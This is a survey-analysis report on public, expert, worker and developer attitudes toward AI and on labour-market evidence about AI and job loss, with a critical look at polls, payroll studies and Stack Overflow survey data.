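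Trust in government is a somewhat better supported explanation. In 19 of Pew's 25 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely than mainly concerned people to trust their country to regulate it. In Greece, 51% of the excited group and 16% of the concerned group did. Concern also tends to be lower in countries where trust is higher, with a correlation of −0.51 calculated from the figures in the table. Without Greece and India, the correlation is only −0.35. Australia and Canada don't fit the pattern, since nearly two-thirds of people there trusted their country to regulate AI and almost half were still mainly concerned.

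It is also unclear whether governments reassure people about AI or people who like AI assume that governments can handle it. In most places, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country on AI, which suggests that many people were partly giving their opinion of the government. Ipsos thinks AI reinforces an existing belief in the United States that the economy favours the rich and powerful.

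General optimism about science and technology may matter more to people's attitudes toward AI than any view specific to AI. *Conditional Values* (2026) analysed provisional data on 40,960 people in 24 countries from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. This optimism was the strongest predictor of a favourable view of AI overall and among the leading predictors in every country. When people were sorted into 11 groups by their values, without using their views on AI, the share with a favourable view of AI ranged only from 49% to 62% across the groups. Optimism about technology helps to explain differences between people, but not why some countries have more optimists than others.

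Age could explain a few points of the gap. In most countries Pew surveyed, older adults were more concerned than younger ones, and poorer countries usually have younger populations. If half of one country's adults are under 35, compared with a quarter in another, and young people are 20 points less concerned than older adults, the age difference alone would make overall concern 5 points lower in the younger country. In the US, however, adults under 30 have recently become almost as concerned as the oldest adults.

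### AI experts and the public

Two studies compare AI specialists with the general public. The larger is Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025). The other is *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), conducted at British universities.

| | McClain and colleagues | Loakman and Lin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who counted as an expert | Authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences who confirmed that they worked on AI | People who said they worked on AI and rated their own knowledge at least 3 out of 5 |
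| Expert sample | 1,013, all in the United States | 76, mostly in Europe |
| Public sample | 5,410, from a probability panel | 212, an opt-in sample |
| Dates | August–October 2024 | 2025 |
| Question | Impact on the United States over 20 years | Impact on society in the long term, such as ten years |
| Experts who were positive | 56% | 33% |
| Public who were positive | 17% | 10% |

Experts were more than three times as likely as the public to be positive in both studies, but the share of experts who were positive was much lower in the second (33%) than in the first (56%). Chance is unlikely to explain this 23-point difference, since its margin of error would be about 11 points if both groups of experts had been random samples.

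Recruitment explains it better than geography does. Most European countries in Pew's 25-country survey were less concerned about AI than the United States, so a mostly European sample should have been more positive, if anything. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and SurveySwap, a site where people fill in one another's surveys. Their public respondents were unusually negative, and 56% thought AI brought no net benefit in any of the areas listed. Loakman and Lin criticise Pew for relying on members of a survey panel, but Pew's probability panel is much sounder than their own opt-in sample.

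Pew's experts may have been unusually positive about AI. People who present at AI conferences have probably made a career of the subject, and Pew couldn't weight the experts to match their profession because there are no reliable figures on its make-up. The two studies also asked different questions. Loakman and Lin asked how respondents perceived AI's impact "to change long-term", which some people may have taken to mean whether things would get better or worse than today. Pew's result is the better guide to the views of Americans who publish or speak about AI, but neither study shows what AI workers in general think.

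In Pew's survey, 63% of male AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of female experts. The overall expert result suggests that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, about 50% of experts would have expected a positive effect, still nearly three times the public's 17%.

Neither study establishes why specialists are more hopeful. They know more about the technology, but they also have more to gain from it. In Pew's survey, 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Loakman and Lin point to a possible conflict of interest over training data, since 31% of practitioners but only 4% of the public thought companies should be free to train models on public data without explicit consent. They found no significant difference between members of the public who worked in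 technology and those who didn't, which suggests that technical familiarity alone doesn't make people optimistic. But the sample included only about 60 technology workers, so they could easily have missed a modest difference.

Experts and the public also share several worries. In Pew's survey, 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and both groups worried more about too little government regulation than too much. They differed most on work, where 73% of experts expected AI to improve how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public, and 39% of experts expected it to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 64% of the public. For truck drivers, however, experts were more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs (62% compared with 33%).

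## How worried are workers about losing their jobs to AI?

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but fewer than one in five employees think their own job is likely to disappear within five years. Both shares rose in 2026.

### Other people's jobs

In June 2026, 71% of adults told Pew they expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs, McClain and Park report. Gallup asked about the next ten years and found that 79% expected fewer jobs, up from 73% in 2025. In a February 2026 YouGov poll, 63% expected fewer jobs.

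Young adults' views shifted the most. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%, matching the share among people aged 30 to 64. In Gallup's surveys, the share of the same age group expecting fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year, while the share expecting AI to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%.

People can expect AI to cause job losses nationally without feeling that their own job is threatened, as the Britons polled in 2023 did. If AI removed one job in ten over the next decade, everyone who expected fewer jobs would be right, and nine in ten workers would also be right to think their own job was safe.

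### Their own jobs

Gallup regularly asks employees how likely it is that new technology, automation or AI will eliminate their job within five years. In a February 2026 survey of 23,717 employees, 18% thought this very or somewhat likely (Kemp, 2026, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). The figure was 23% among the roughly 41% of employees whose employer had adopted AI, which implies about 15% among everyone else.

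Other pollsters ask about worry and usually get higher numbers. Gallup separately asks workers whether they worry that technology could make their job obsolete, and Saad (2026) gives the latest result in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*. In an October 2024 survey of workers, 52% were worried about how employers would use AI in future and 36% were hopeful (Lin and Parker, 2025, *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use*). Fewer expected to suffer from it themselves. Verasight's *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job* (2026) covers a single year, and Konduparty (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll about whole households.

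| Survey | Date | Who answered | Answer | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup (Kemp) | February 2026 | Employees | Own job likely to go within five years | 18% |
| Gallup (Saad) | August 2026 | Workers | Worried technology could make own job obsolete | 27% |
| Pew (Lin and Parker) | October 2024 | Workers | AI will mean fewer job opportunities for them | 32% |
| Verasight | December 2025–January 2026 | All adults | Concerned about AI taking own job in 2026 | 23% |
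| Reuters/Ipsos (Konduparty) | June 2026 | All adults | Worried AI could put them or a household member out of work | 53% |

Verasight's 23% is a share of all adults, including the 28% who said they didn't work. Among people with a job, the share is 32%. That is much higher than the 18% in Gallup's February survey, even though Verasight asked about one year and Gallup about five. As in the polls on human extinction, people can be concerned about something without expecting it to happen.

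YouGov began asking working adults about automation within their lifetime well before ChatGPT and repeats the question twice a year, so the results can be compared before and after its release. But each survey has only 460 to 568 respondents, according to Our World in Data's *How worried are Americans about being automated out of a job?* (2026), so a change of less than about 6 points could be chance. Younger workers also have more reason to worry, whatever they think of AI, because "within your lifetime" covers more years for them.

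Gallup's survey series show fear of job loss rising, though by different amounts. The share of workers who thought their job was likely to disappear within five years was 13% in 2019 and 14% in 2023. It was 15% in 2024 and 2025, then 18% in 2026, according to Gallup's early-2026 workforce survey. With more than 20,000 respondents, a 3-point rise is very unlikely to be chance.

The rise in worry about obsolescence is larger and rests on weaker evidence. Worry went up 7 points in a year, from 20% to 27%, but only 507 of the 1,200 people interviewed for Gallup's *Work and Education* (2026) had a job. If the 2025 survey included a similar number, the formula for a simple random sample gives a margin of error of about 5 points for the change. Gallup's published margin for the full sample is about 1.4 times what that formula gives. The same adjustment raises the margin for the change to about 7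 points, so the rise is on the borderline of what chance could produce.

An earlier rise on the same question is more informative about knowledge workers. Gallup found that the share of workers worried about their jobs becoming obsolete rose from 15% in 2021 to 22% in 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release. Among college graduates it rose from 8% to 20%, while among workers without a degree it stayed at about 24%.

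### An average risk of 20%

None of these questions shows how large a risk people think they face, since one person may use "somewhat likely" to mean 30% and another to mean 70%. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked workers to estimate the probability that they would lose their jobs because of generative AI within two years. They surveyed 25,146 American workers in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026, of whom about 7,500 used generative AI at work.

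The average answer was 20%. People who used generative AI at work gave 25% on average, and people who didn't gave 18%.

Most workers put their own risk well below the average answer. Among non-users, 53% answered below 5%. The non-users' average was 18%, so the other 47% must have averaged between 33% and 38%. Among users, 40% answered below 5% and 10% answered above 50%. Most of the average comes from a minority of very worried workers, some of whom may have answered 50% because they had no idea.

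The sample also has weaknesses. Hartley and colleagues drew it at random from a panel run by Dynata, a commercial survey company, but people chose to join the panel, so the sample is opt-in. Careless answers would also inflate the result, because someone who types a random number between 0 and 100 gives 50 on average. If 8% of respondents had done that, the average among the rest would be about 17%. The survey included attention checks, which should have caught some of these people.

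The 20% average also comes from a single wave. Hartley and colleagues did not ask the question in December 2024, asked only AI users in the next four waves, and first asked both users and non-users in March 2026. The overall average and the 18% for non-users therefore come from roughly a sixth of the full sample. Even the March 2026 wave left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because their questionnaire ended before the question. If one worker in ten had never heard of it, and those workers would have put their risk at 5%, the average would fall to 18.5%.

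### Comparing the risk with ordinary job loss

Hartley and colleagues compare the 20% with job loss from all causes. In a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason at 13% on average. The actual rate in government survey data was 16%. A 20% risk from AI alone looks very high by comparison, and they describe it in their conclusion as slightly higher than the total two-year rate.

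But both the 13% and the 16% cover one year, while the 20% covers two. A worker with a 13% chance of losing their job each year has an 87% chance of keeping it, so over two years the chance of losing it at least once is

1 − 0.87² ≈ 24%

At the actual rate of 16% a year, the two-year risk of job loss is 1 − 0.84², or about 29%. The AI estimate is therefore lower than the total risk, but it is still about four-fifths of the 24% workers expected and two-thirds of the actual 29%. Both two-year figures are probably somewhat too high, because some people lose jobs repeatedly while others hardly ever do.

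In this comparison, workers still attribute a surprisingly large part of their job-loss risk to AI. In early 2026, Gallup found that only 1% of people unemployed because of a layoff named AI or automation as the main reason, though workers don't always know why their employer let them go. The two sets of expectations are also harder to compare because they come from different people in different years. And people asked about one vivid cause may give it a higher number than they would if they had to divide their total risk among several.

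### Why do heavier users worry more?

Workers who use AI more are more worried about losing their jobs to it. In Hartley and colleagues' data, an extra ten hours of use a week is associated with a 3.2-percentage-point higher estimate of the risk, after controlling for broad occupation group, gender, race, age and education. The effect is modest. The typical user spends five hours a week with AI, and going from five to fifteen would raise an average estimate from about 25% to 28%.

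The tasks people use AI for also differ. Hartley and colleagues split the users at the median into a more fearful and a less fearful half:

| Task | Share of more fearful half using AI for it | Share of less fearful half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% |
| Critical thinking | 22.6% | 23.9% |
| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% |

These figures imply that about 57% of people who used AI for programming were in the more fearful half, compared with 41% of those who used it for writing. Hartley and colleagues suggest that workers learn what AI can do by using it. Someone who uses AI to help with an email sees a faster way to do a minor task, while a programmer who watches it produce working code sees it do the main part of the job.

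That is plausible, but the results for particular occupations only partly support it. Software developers who used AI put their risk at 26.4%, barely above the average for all users. Marketing agents, who were among the most likely to use AI for writing, put theirs at 38.4%, though the survey included only 14 of them. Lawyers also used it heavily for writing but put theirs at 10.9%. Occupation may matter more than the task, and the table doesn't adjust for it.

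The link between hours and fear is also only a correlation. Workers who already fear for their jobs may practise with AI to protect themselves, or employers who want to cut staff may push AI hardest. Hartley and colleagues consider this second possibility a risk in their analysis of job postings.

*Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* (Makridis, 2026) analysed four waves of Gallup data that followed the same workers from 2023 to early 2026. In most waves, people who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to think their job was very likely to disappear within five years. Only about 3% to 4% of all workers thought this, so most heavy users did not.

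Frequent AI use was less strongly linked to fear among workers who felt well treated. The link was 6.8 points weaker among those who felt most respected than among others, and 11.1 points weaker among those who felt that their organisation cared about their wellbeing. Among people who rarely used AI, good management made little difference to this fear. These differences held when Makridis followed the same person over time, so they don't simply reflect some people being more positive about both their manager and their prospects. But a worker who hears rumours of layoffs may feel less respected as a result, and the article's title implies more certainty about which comes first than its evidence supports.

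### Do job postings and layoffs match the fear?

Hartley and colleagues also checked whether workers in occupations more exposed to AI have been losing ground. Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Their main measure dates from before most people used chatbots, and is based on whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. They compared changes across 85 occupation groups before and after ChatGPT's release, using this model:

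outcome = occupation effect + month effect + β × (exposure × after release)

The occupation effect removes permanent differences between occupations, and the month effect removes shocks that hit all of them together, such as a rise in interest rates. β is the extra change in more exposed occupations after ChatGPT appeared. To make β easier to interpret, Hartley and colleagues converted exposure into the share of workers they expected to use AI.

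For every ten points of expected AI use, job postings fell by an extra 2.7%, but the 95% range runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 3%. The share of employed people who became unemployed each month rose by an extra 0.14 points (range −0.10 to 0.37), from a typical level of about 1.1%. Neither effect is statistically significant, nor is the effect on people leaving the labour force.

Hartley and colleagues conclude that workers' fears "are not borne out". Their results count against mass displacement by 2025, but don't fully support that conclusion. An extra 0.37 points a month would add up to about 8.5 points over two years. Workers' own estimates of their risk differ by less than that, at 21% in more exposed occupations and 16% in less exposed ones. If expected use differs by about ten points between the two groups, the test can't rule out that the more exposed workers are right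 to be more worried.

When Hartley and colleagues replaced their exposure measure with one from the AI company Anthropic, they did find a significant effect, with postings falling by an extra 11% for every ten points of expected use. They doubt this result because Anthropic's measure draws on how people actually use AI, and struggling firms may both adopt AI and cut hiring. Their objection is reasonable, but they are wrong to say in their conclusion that all their results hold with the alternative measure, since the result for postings does not.

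Timing is the larger problem. The postings data end in February 2025 and the unemployment data in November 2025, but the workers who gave the 20% average in March 2026 were predicting what would happen by March 2028. Coding agents came into wide use during that gap. Hartley and colleagues say they can't tell whether workers are misjudging the technology or correctly foreseeing losses that haven't happened yet.

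### What fear does, even if it is mistaken

People who expect to lose their jobs change their behaviour before it happens. Hartley and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which households cut their spending when they expected a layoff, and another in which the risk of a layoff changed how people looked for work. A couple who think one of them may be out of work next year might put off buying a car. If enough couples did the same, car dealers would lose sales even if AI never replaced anyone.

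Workers' fear of losing their jobs affects employers as well. Makridis compared the same workers at times when they thought their job was at least somewhat likely to disappear and at times when they didn't. When they did, they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be actively looking for another job. Their engagement scores were also 0.20 standard deviations lower, enough to move a worker from the median to about the 42nd percentile, and burnout was higher by a similar amount. This comparison rules out differences in personality, but not a change at work that affects all of these measures at once. If a company loses its biggest customer, for example, its workers may well be anxious and disengaged for reasons that have little to do with AI.

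### "AI replacement dysfunction"

In *Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction (AIRD)*, McNamara and Thornton (2025), of the University of Florida's psychiatry department, propose that fear of losing one's job or becoming obsolete because of AI can amount to a clinical condition. They describe the fear as intense, persistent and often severe enough to interfere with daily life. Patients might have insomnia, anxiety, hopelessness or a sense that their skills no longer matter, without another psychiatric disorder to explain it. McNamara and Thornton suggest treating it with existing talking therapies and help in building a sense of self beyond work.

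Hartley and colleagues write that psychiatrists have "identified" the syndrome, but McNamara and Thornton call it a proposed construct and note that it is not a formal diagnosis. McNamara and Thornton predict how patients will present, but their paper contains no patient data.

They also offer a five-item questionnaire, with each item scored from 0 to 4, and suggest that a total of 10 or more may indicate distress worth exploring. They acknowledge that nobody has validated it or established a cut-off. The first two items are worry about AI replacing one's job and a feeling that one's skills are becoming obsolete. A translator whose clients have moved to machine translation could score 8 on those two just by being realistic, and would then need only 2 points from the other three items to reach 10.

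There is better evidence for a broader link between fear and poor mental health, though it doesn't establish a separate disorder. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a 2026 review, cites studies in which workers who felt threatened by AI had more anxiety and depression and were less satisfied with their jobs. People who are already anxious may be quicker to expect the worst about their jobs. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, treats the fear of replacement as one part of a wider anxiety about AI. To show that AIRD is a separate condition, researchers would have to follow patients and find that they differ from people with ordinary anxiety or depression, and from people distressed about an impending job loss unrelated to AI.

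## Have the feared job losses happened?

American payroll data through mid-2026 show no mass displacement of knowledge workers by AI. They do show employers hiring fewer people in their early twenties for jobs where AI can do most of the work, and economists disagree about how much of that decline AI has caused.

### How economists look for an effect

Total employment is a poor guide to AI's effect because it rises and falls for many reasons. Most economists instead compare more and less exposed occupations before and after AI tools spread, as Hartley and colleagues do. This comparison shows AI's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

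Suppose accounting jobs fall by 5% after ChatGPT's release while roofing jobs rise by 5%. Attributing the ten-point gap to AI assumes that accounting would have grown as fast as roofing without it. If firms had hired too many accountants during the pandemic and were now cutting back, the comparison would count those cuts as an effect of AI. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years and adjust for other differences, but an unmeasured difference could still bias the estimate.

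### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, the largest payroll provider in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. Its data cover the period when coding agents came into wide use, which Hartley and colleagues' data mostly miss. The paper ranks occupations by exposure to AI and divides them into fifths.

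Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The difference was much larger among workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Compared with where it would be if it had kept pace, employment of young workers in exposed jobs was short by

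1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

By July 2025, employment of the youngest software developers was 20% below its late-2022 peak, and employment of the youngest customer service workers was nearly 11% below, according to ADP Research. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the figures monthly, reported in October 2026 that developer employment had fallen a lot among 22-to-25-year-olds, fallen modestly among the next-youngest groups, and grown among older developers.

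The decline came mainly from reduced hiring. After 2022 young workers became less likely to leave their employers, and that likelihood fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. If a firm had 100 junior analysts, lost 25 a year to resignation or promotion, and hired 20 replacements a year instead of 25, it would have 85 after three years without dismissing anyone. A study of American résumés and job postings by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) also found fewer people entering junior roles.

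Two further results suggest that AI contributed to the job losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to distinguish occupations where AI mostly does tasks for people (automation) from those where it mostly helps people do them (augmentation). Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment fell by about 10 percentage points more for each standard deviation increase in automation, while augmentation made no clear difference. Employment in the most exposed jobs also fell most, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most, but those states probably differ in other ways, such as having more technology firms.

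### Do national figures agree?

The researchers' panel of ADP clients has too many large firms and too few shops and restaurants to represent all employers, and it leaves out firms that opened or closed. The researchers therefore compared it with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey, which was available up to 2024.

| Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds, 2022–2024: most exposed fifth of occupations minus least exposed | ADP | Household survey |
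| --- | --- | --- |
| All industries | −13 points | −2 points (95% range −6 to +1) |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points (−35 to −7) |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points (+10 to +39) |

The national gap is small enough to be due to chance. The two sources nearly match in the office industries, which employ many of the programmers, analysts and bank staff at the center of this debate. They disagree mostly in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weighted its 2024 survey. It would be a mistake to apply the 19% figure to the whole economy, but the weakness among young office workers is unlikely to be specific to ADP's clients.

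### Studies that find little or no effect

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found limited effects on employment and wages in Denmark. In the United States, Hartley and colleagues found no significant effect, which they say agrees with a study of job postings by Audoly and colleagues (2026). But postings may be a poor measure of demand, because AI also makes it easier for employers to advertise jobs they have little intention of filling.

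Hartley and colleagues also cite Hyman and colleagues' (2026) study of California unemployment insurance claims to support their result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the same study as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. Both descriptions could be accurate, because an effect on graduates could be too small to show up among all workers.

Some researchers compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. Steele and Cruz describe a study of nearly 22,000 firms by the payments company Ramp and the workforce-data company Revelio Labs. Firms that spent the most on AI, about $33 per employee a month, grew their headcount by 10.2% over the next two years, largely in entry-level roles. Steele and Cruz doubt that such modest spending caused so much growth. A firm that is already expanding also has more reason to buy new software.

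Payroll records also leave out freelancers, who may be the easiest workers to replace because a client can stop ordering work from them. Steele and Cruz cite a study by Demirci and colleagues in which freelance postings for writing and programming fell by about 21%.

These findings conflict less than the headlines suggest, because the studies that find little job loss mostly look at workers of all ages, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find little job loss in that group.

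### The 1.5 million missing jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, give the figures as about 31.9 million actual jobs and 33.4 million on the 2005 to 2019 trend. The Burning Glass Institute studies the labour market. RAISE US is a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, with backing from two dozen companies and philanthropies, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

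About 700,000 of the 1.5 million shortfall is an observed drop in white-collar employment since April 2023, a period when the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 are jobs that would exist if white-collar employment had risen to the trend line, so that number depends on how the trend is drawn. If the trend had grown half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019, it would have reached about 32.3 million and the shortfall would be about 400,000. If it had grown 0.7 points more slowly, there would be no shortfall.

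Slower growth would be expected even without AI, because the working-age population may be growing more slowly than it did between 2005 and 2019, and no industry keeps adding staff at the same rate forever. The 700,000 figure is a better guide to what has happened, though it includes any correction of earlier overhiring.

The researchers say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". A fall in total employment can't establish this, because it could also come from dismissals. The ADP hiring figures are better evidence. The report also found that, in industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while it barely changed across the wider economy. The decline is small, since a share that averaged 20% would now be between 18.4% and 19.4%.

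### Interest rates, overhiring and remote work

The main rival explanations for weak entry-level hiring all involve changes that happened around the time of ChatGPT's release. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before the release, and higher borrowing costs make firms reluctant to hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and the gap between the most and least exposed young workers stayed at about 18 points. Their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture software companies that stopped hiring when funding became scarce. The timing is stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation, because the gap kept widening after rates began to fall.

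Overhiring explains an earlier part of the decline. During the pandemic, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to those in the least exposed jobs, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom and were complete by November 2022. The other 17 took young exposed workers below their relative position in 2018 and 2019. Overhiring could explain the rest only if firms kept overcorrecting for more than three years. The result is also much the same when technology firms, where the hiring boom was most notorious, are excluded.

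Remote work is harder to rule out as a cause. Training new graduates is harder when their colleagues are at home, and the jobs people can do from home are often the jobs AI can help with. Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied postings and new hires in four English-speaking countries from 2017 to 2025. They found a correlation of 0.7 between how suitable a job is for remote work and how exposed it is to AI, and concluded that remote work explained the fall in entry-level hiring better than AI did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could with ADP data and still found that AI exposure predicted a decline. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which remote work can hardly explain.

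Adjusting for education narrows the gap the most. The pandemic disrupted the schooling of today's young graduates, who are more likely than other young people to seek exposed jobs. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap halved from 18 points to 9. Adjusting for education, interest rates and remote work together left a gap of 8 points, with a 95% range from a fall of 19 to a rise of 3. They argue that the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. That is plausible, and exposed jobs with few graduates have declined too. But in occupations where most workers have degrees, young people's employment fell by amounts that differed only slightly by exposure, which suggests that something else is also hurting graduates.

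AI probably accounts for some of the 19%, but not all of it. The Stanford lab says that with the broadest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier declines were probably not due to AI. That makes sense, since few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months of its release.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Hartley and colleagues report that several big companies, including Amazon, IBM and Verizon, have given AI as one reason for cutting many jobs since 2025. The best-known American count of such layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. It adds up the job cuts employers announce and sorts them by stated reason.

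A count like this depends on what companies choose to say. "Because of AI" could mean that software now does the work, that managers expect it to do so next year, or that the company is cutting its wage bill to pay for data centres. Critics accuse some companies of "AI washing", or using AI as an excuse. An executive who hired too many people in 2021 may look better telling investors that the company is becoming more efficient. The count can also miss real losses, since the firm that shrank from 100 junior analysts to 85 by hiring fewer people would have announced nothing.

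Layoffs due to AI still seemed uncommon in early 2026. In Gallup's survey, 1% of laid-off people named AI as the main reason. Young workers are also leaving jobs exposed to AI at a falling rate, which fits this but isn't conclusive. That rate normally includes people who resign, so if fewer people resign when jobs are hard to find, that could hide a rise in layoffs. Few companies publish what researchers would need to test their explanations for layoffs: which jobs they cut, whether AI could do them, and whether the same work still got done with fewer people.

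### Why a worker could still be afraid

A serious loss of jobs among young workers can leave average employment almost unchanged. In November 2022, people aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the Stanford lab's sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, so this group made up about 4% of all workers. Its employment growth was 21 percentage points lower than that of other young workers. Even if AI caused that entire gap, the loss would equal about 0.9% of total employment, in a sample that grew by 6%.

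People who have jobs also have reason to care about hiring. If someone has a 10% chance of losing their job and would need three months to find another, they would lose 0.3 months of work on average. If employers hire less and the search takes six months, the average loss doubles. A 24-year-old programmer could therefore be right to worry about being laid off, even though layoffs are no more common than before.

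Employment data offer less support for experienced workers' fears, because the number of them in exposed jobs has been growing. Whether their fears are justified depends mostly on what AI will be able to do in the next few years. Workers in Hartley and colleagues' survey put the chance of losing their own job to AI at 20% on average. Weak hiring does not by itself justify that estimate, since it mostly harms people who are looking for work.

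## How do software developers judge AI tools?

Most software developers like AI tools but check the results. In the best-known yearly survey of developers, 62% viewed AI tools favourably in 2026, but only 7% trusted AI with important decisions. Most of the survey's sharp fall in support for AI in 2025 probably came from a change in who answered.

### Four years of Stack Overflow surveys

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has surveyed developers every year since 2011 and added questions about AI in 2023. The AI results for 2023 to 2025 come from *Hype or not?* (2023), the *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) and Stack Overflow (2025), and the latest come from Stack Overflow (2026).

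| Year | Responses | Using AI tools | Favourable view | Trust the accuracy of AI output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 90,000 | 44% | 77% | 42% |
| 2024 | Over 65,000 | 62% | 72% | 43% |
| 2025 | Over 49,000 | 79% | 60% | 33% |
| 2026 | 30,903 | Question changed | 62% | Question changed |

Stack Overflow has published other figures for some of these results. Stack Overflow (2023) put trust at 48% in a press release headline, but the individual answers add up to 42%. For 2025, the company has given 33%, 31% and 29% in different places, while the individual answers add up to 32.7%.

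Anyone can take the survey, so it is an opt-in sample. Stack Overflow promotes it mainly through its own website, blog and email list, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains, and frequent visitors are more likely to see it. OECD.AI, the OECD's observatory of AI policy, also expects respondents to be highly engaged with the site, according to its note on the *Stack Overflow Survey*. The survey platform blocks users in Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, according to Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026).

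This bias may have grown as AI spread. The number of responses fell by about two-thirds between 2023 and 2026, and 64% of respondents in 2026 said they were visiting Stack Overflow less for simple questions. Developers who have stopped visiting because a chatbot answers their questions are less likely to see the survey invitation, and they probably like AI more than those who stayed. If they made up 30% of all developers but 10% of respondents, and their favourable share were 20 points higher, the survey would understate developers' favourable views by 4 points ((0.3 − 0.1) × 20). The real figures are unknown, but the survey represents Stack Overflow users better than developers in general.

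### Why the fall in 2025 is smaller than it looks

In 2024, Stack Overflow evidently asked only people who used AI tools or planned to whether they viewed them favourably. Of the 60,907 people who said whether they used the tools, about 46,000 did or planned to, and the question about favourable views got 45,873 answers. In 2025, Stack Overflow must have asked everybody, including the 16.2% who didn't use AI and had no plans to, because 33,662 people answered the question about use and 33,412 answered the one about favourable views.

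That group is unlikely to contain many fans of AI. If none of them had a favourable view, the share among everyone else in 2025 was

59.7 / (100 − 16.2) ≈ 71%

which is almost the same as the 72% in 2024. If one in five of them did have a favourable view, the share among everyone else was about 67%. On a like-for-like basis, favourable views therefore probably fell by between 1 and 5 points, and not by 12.

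The 2024 and 2025 trust figures are also hard to compare. The 2024 question got 37,302 answers, close to the number of people who were already using AI, while the 2025 question went to users and non-users alike. Even if no non-user trusted AI in 2025, trust among users was at most about 42%. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users and 30% of weekly users trusted AI that year, which implies at least 38% among all users if occasional users trusted it at least as much as non-users did. Trust among users therefore fell from 43% in 2024 by about 1 to 5 points.

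In Stack Overflow's surveys, 34% of professional developers rated AI as good or very good at complex tasks in 2024, and 29% did in 2025. The 2025 survey added an answer for people who didn't use AI for such tasks or didn't know, and 15% chose it. Excluding them, the 2025 figure is also 34%. Negative ratings rose from 45% to 49% on the same basis, so some developers probably came to think less of the tools.

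*Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), Stack Overflow's announcement of its 2025 survey results, reports that developers' use of AI rose while their trust in it fell. Use did rise, but the fall in trust is mostly a result of including people who had decided not to use AI.

The small rise in favourable views in 2026, from 60% to 62%, is also hard to interpret. Only 14,428 of the 30,903 respondents answered the question, and few of them seem to have been non-users. On the trust question, which got almost as many answers, 0.5% chose "Not sure / I do not use AI tools", whereas more than a fifth of respondents didn't use AI a year earlier. If mainly users answered the 2026 question, the fairer comparison is with the 67% to 71% estimated above for 2025, and on that comparison favourable views fell.

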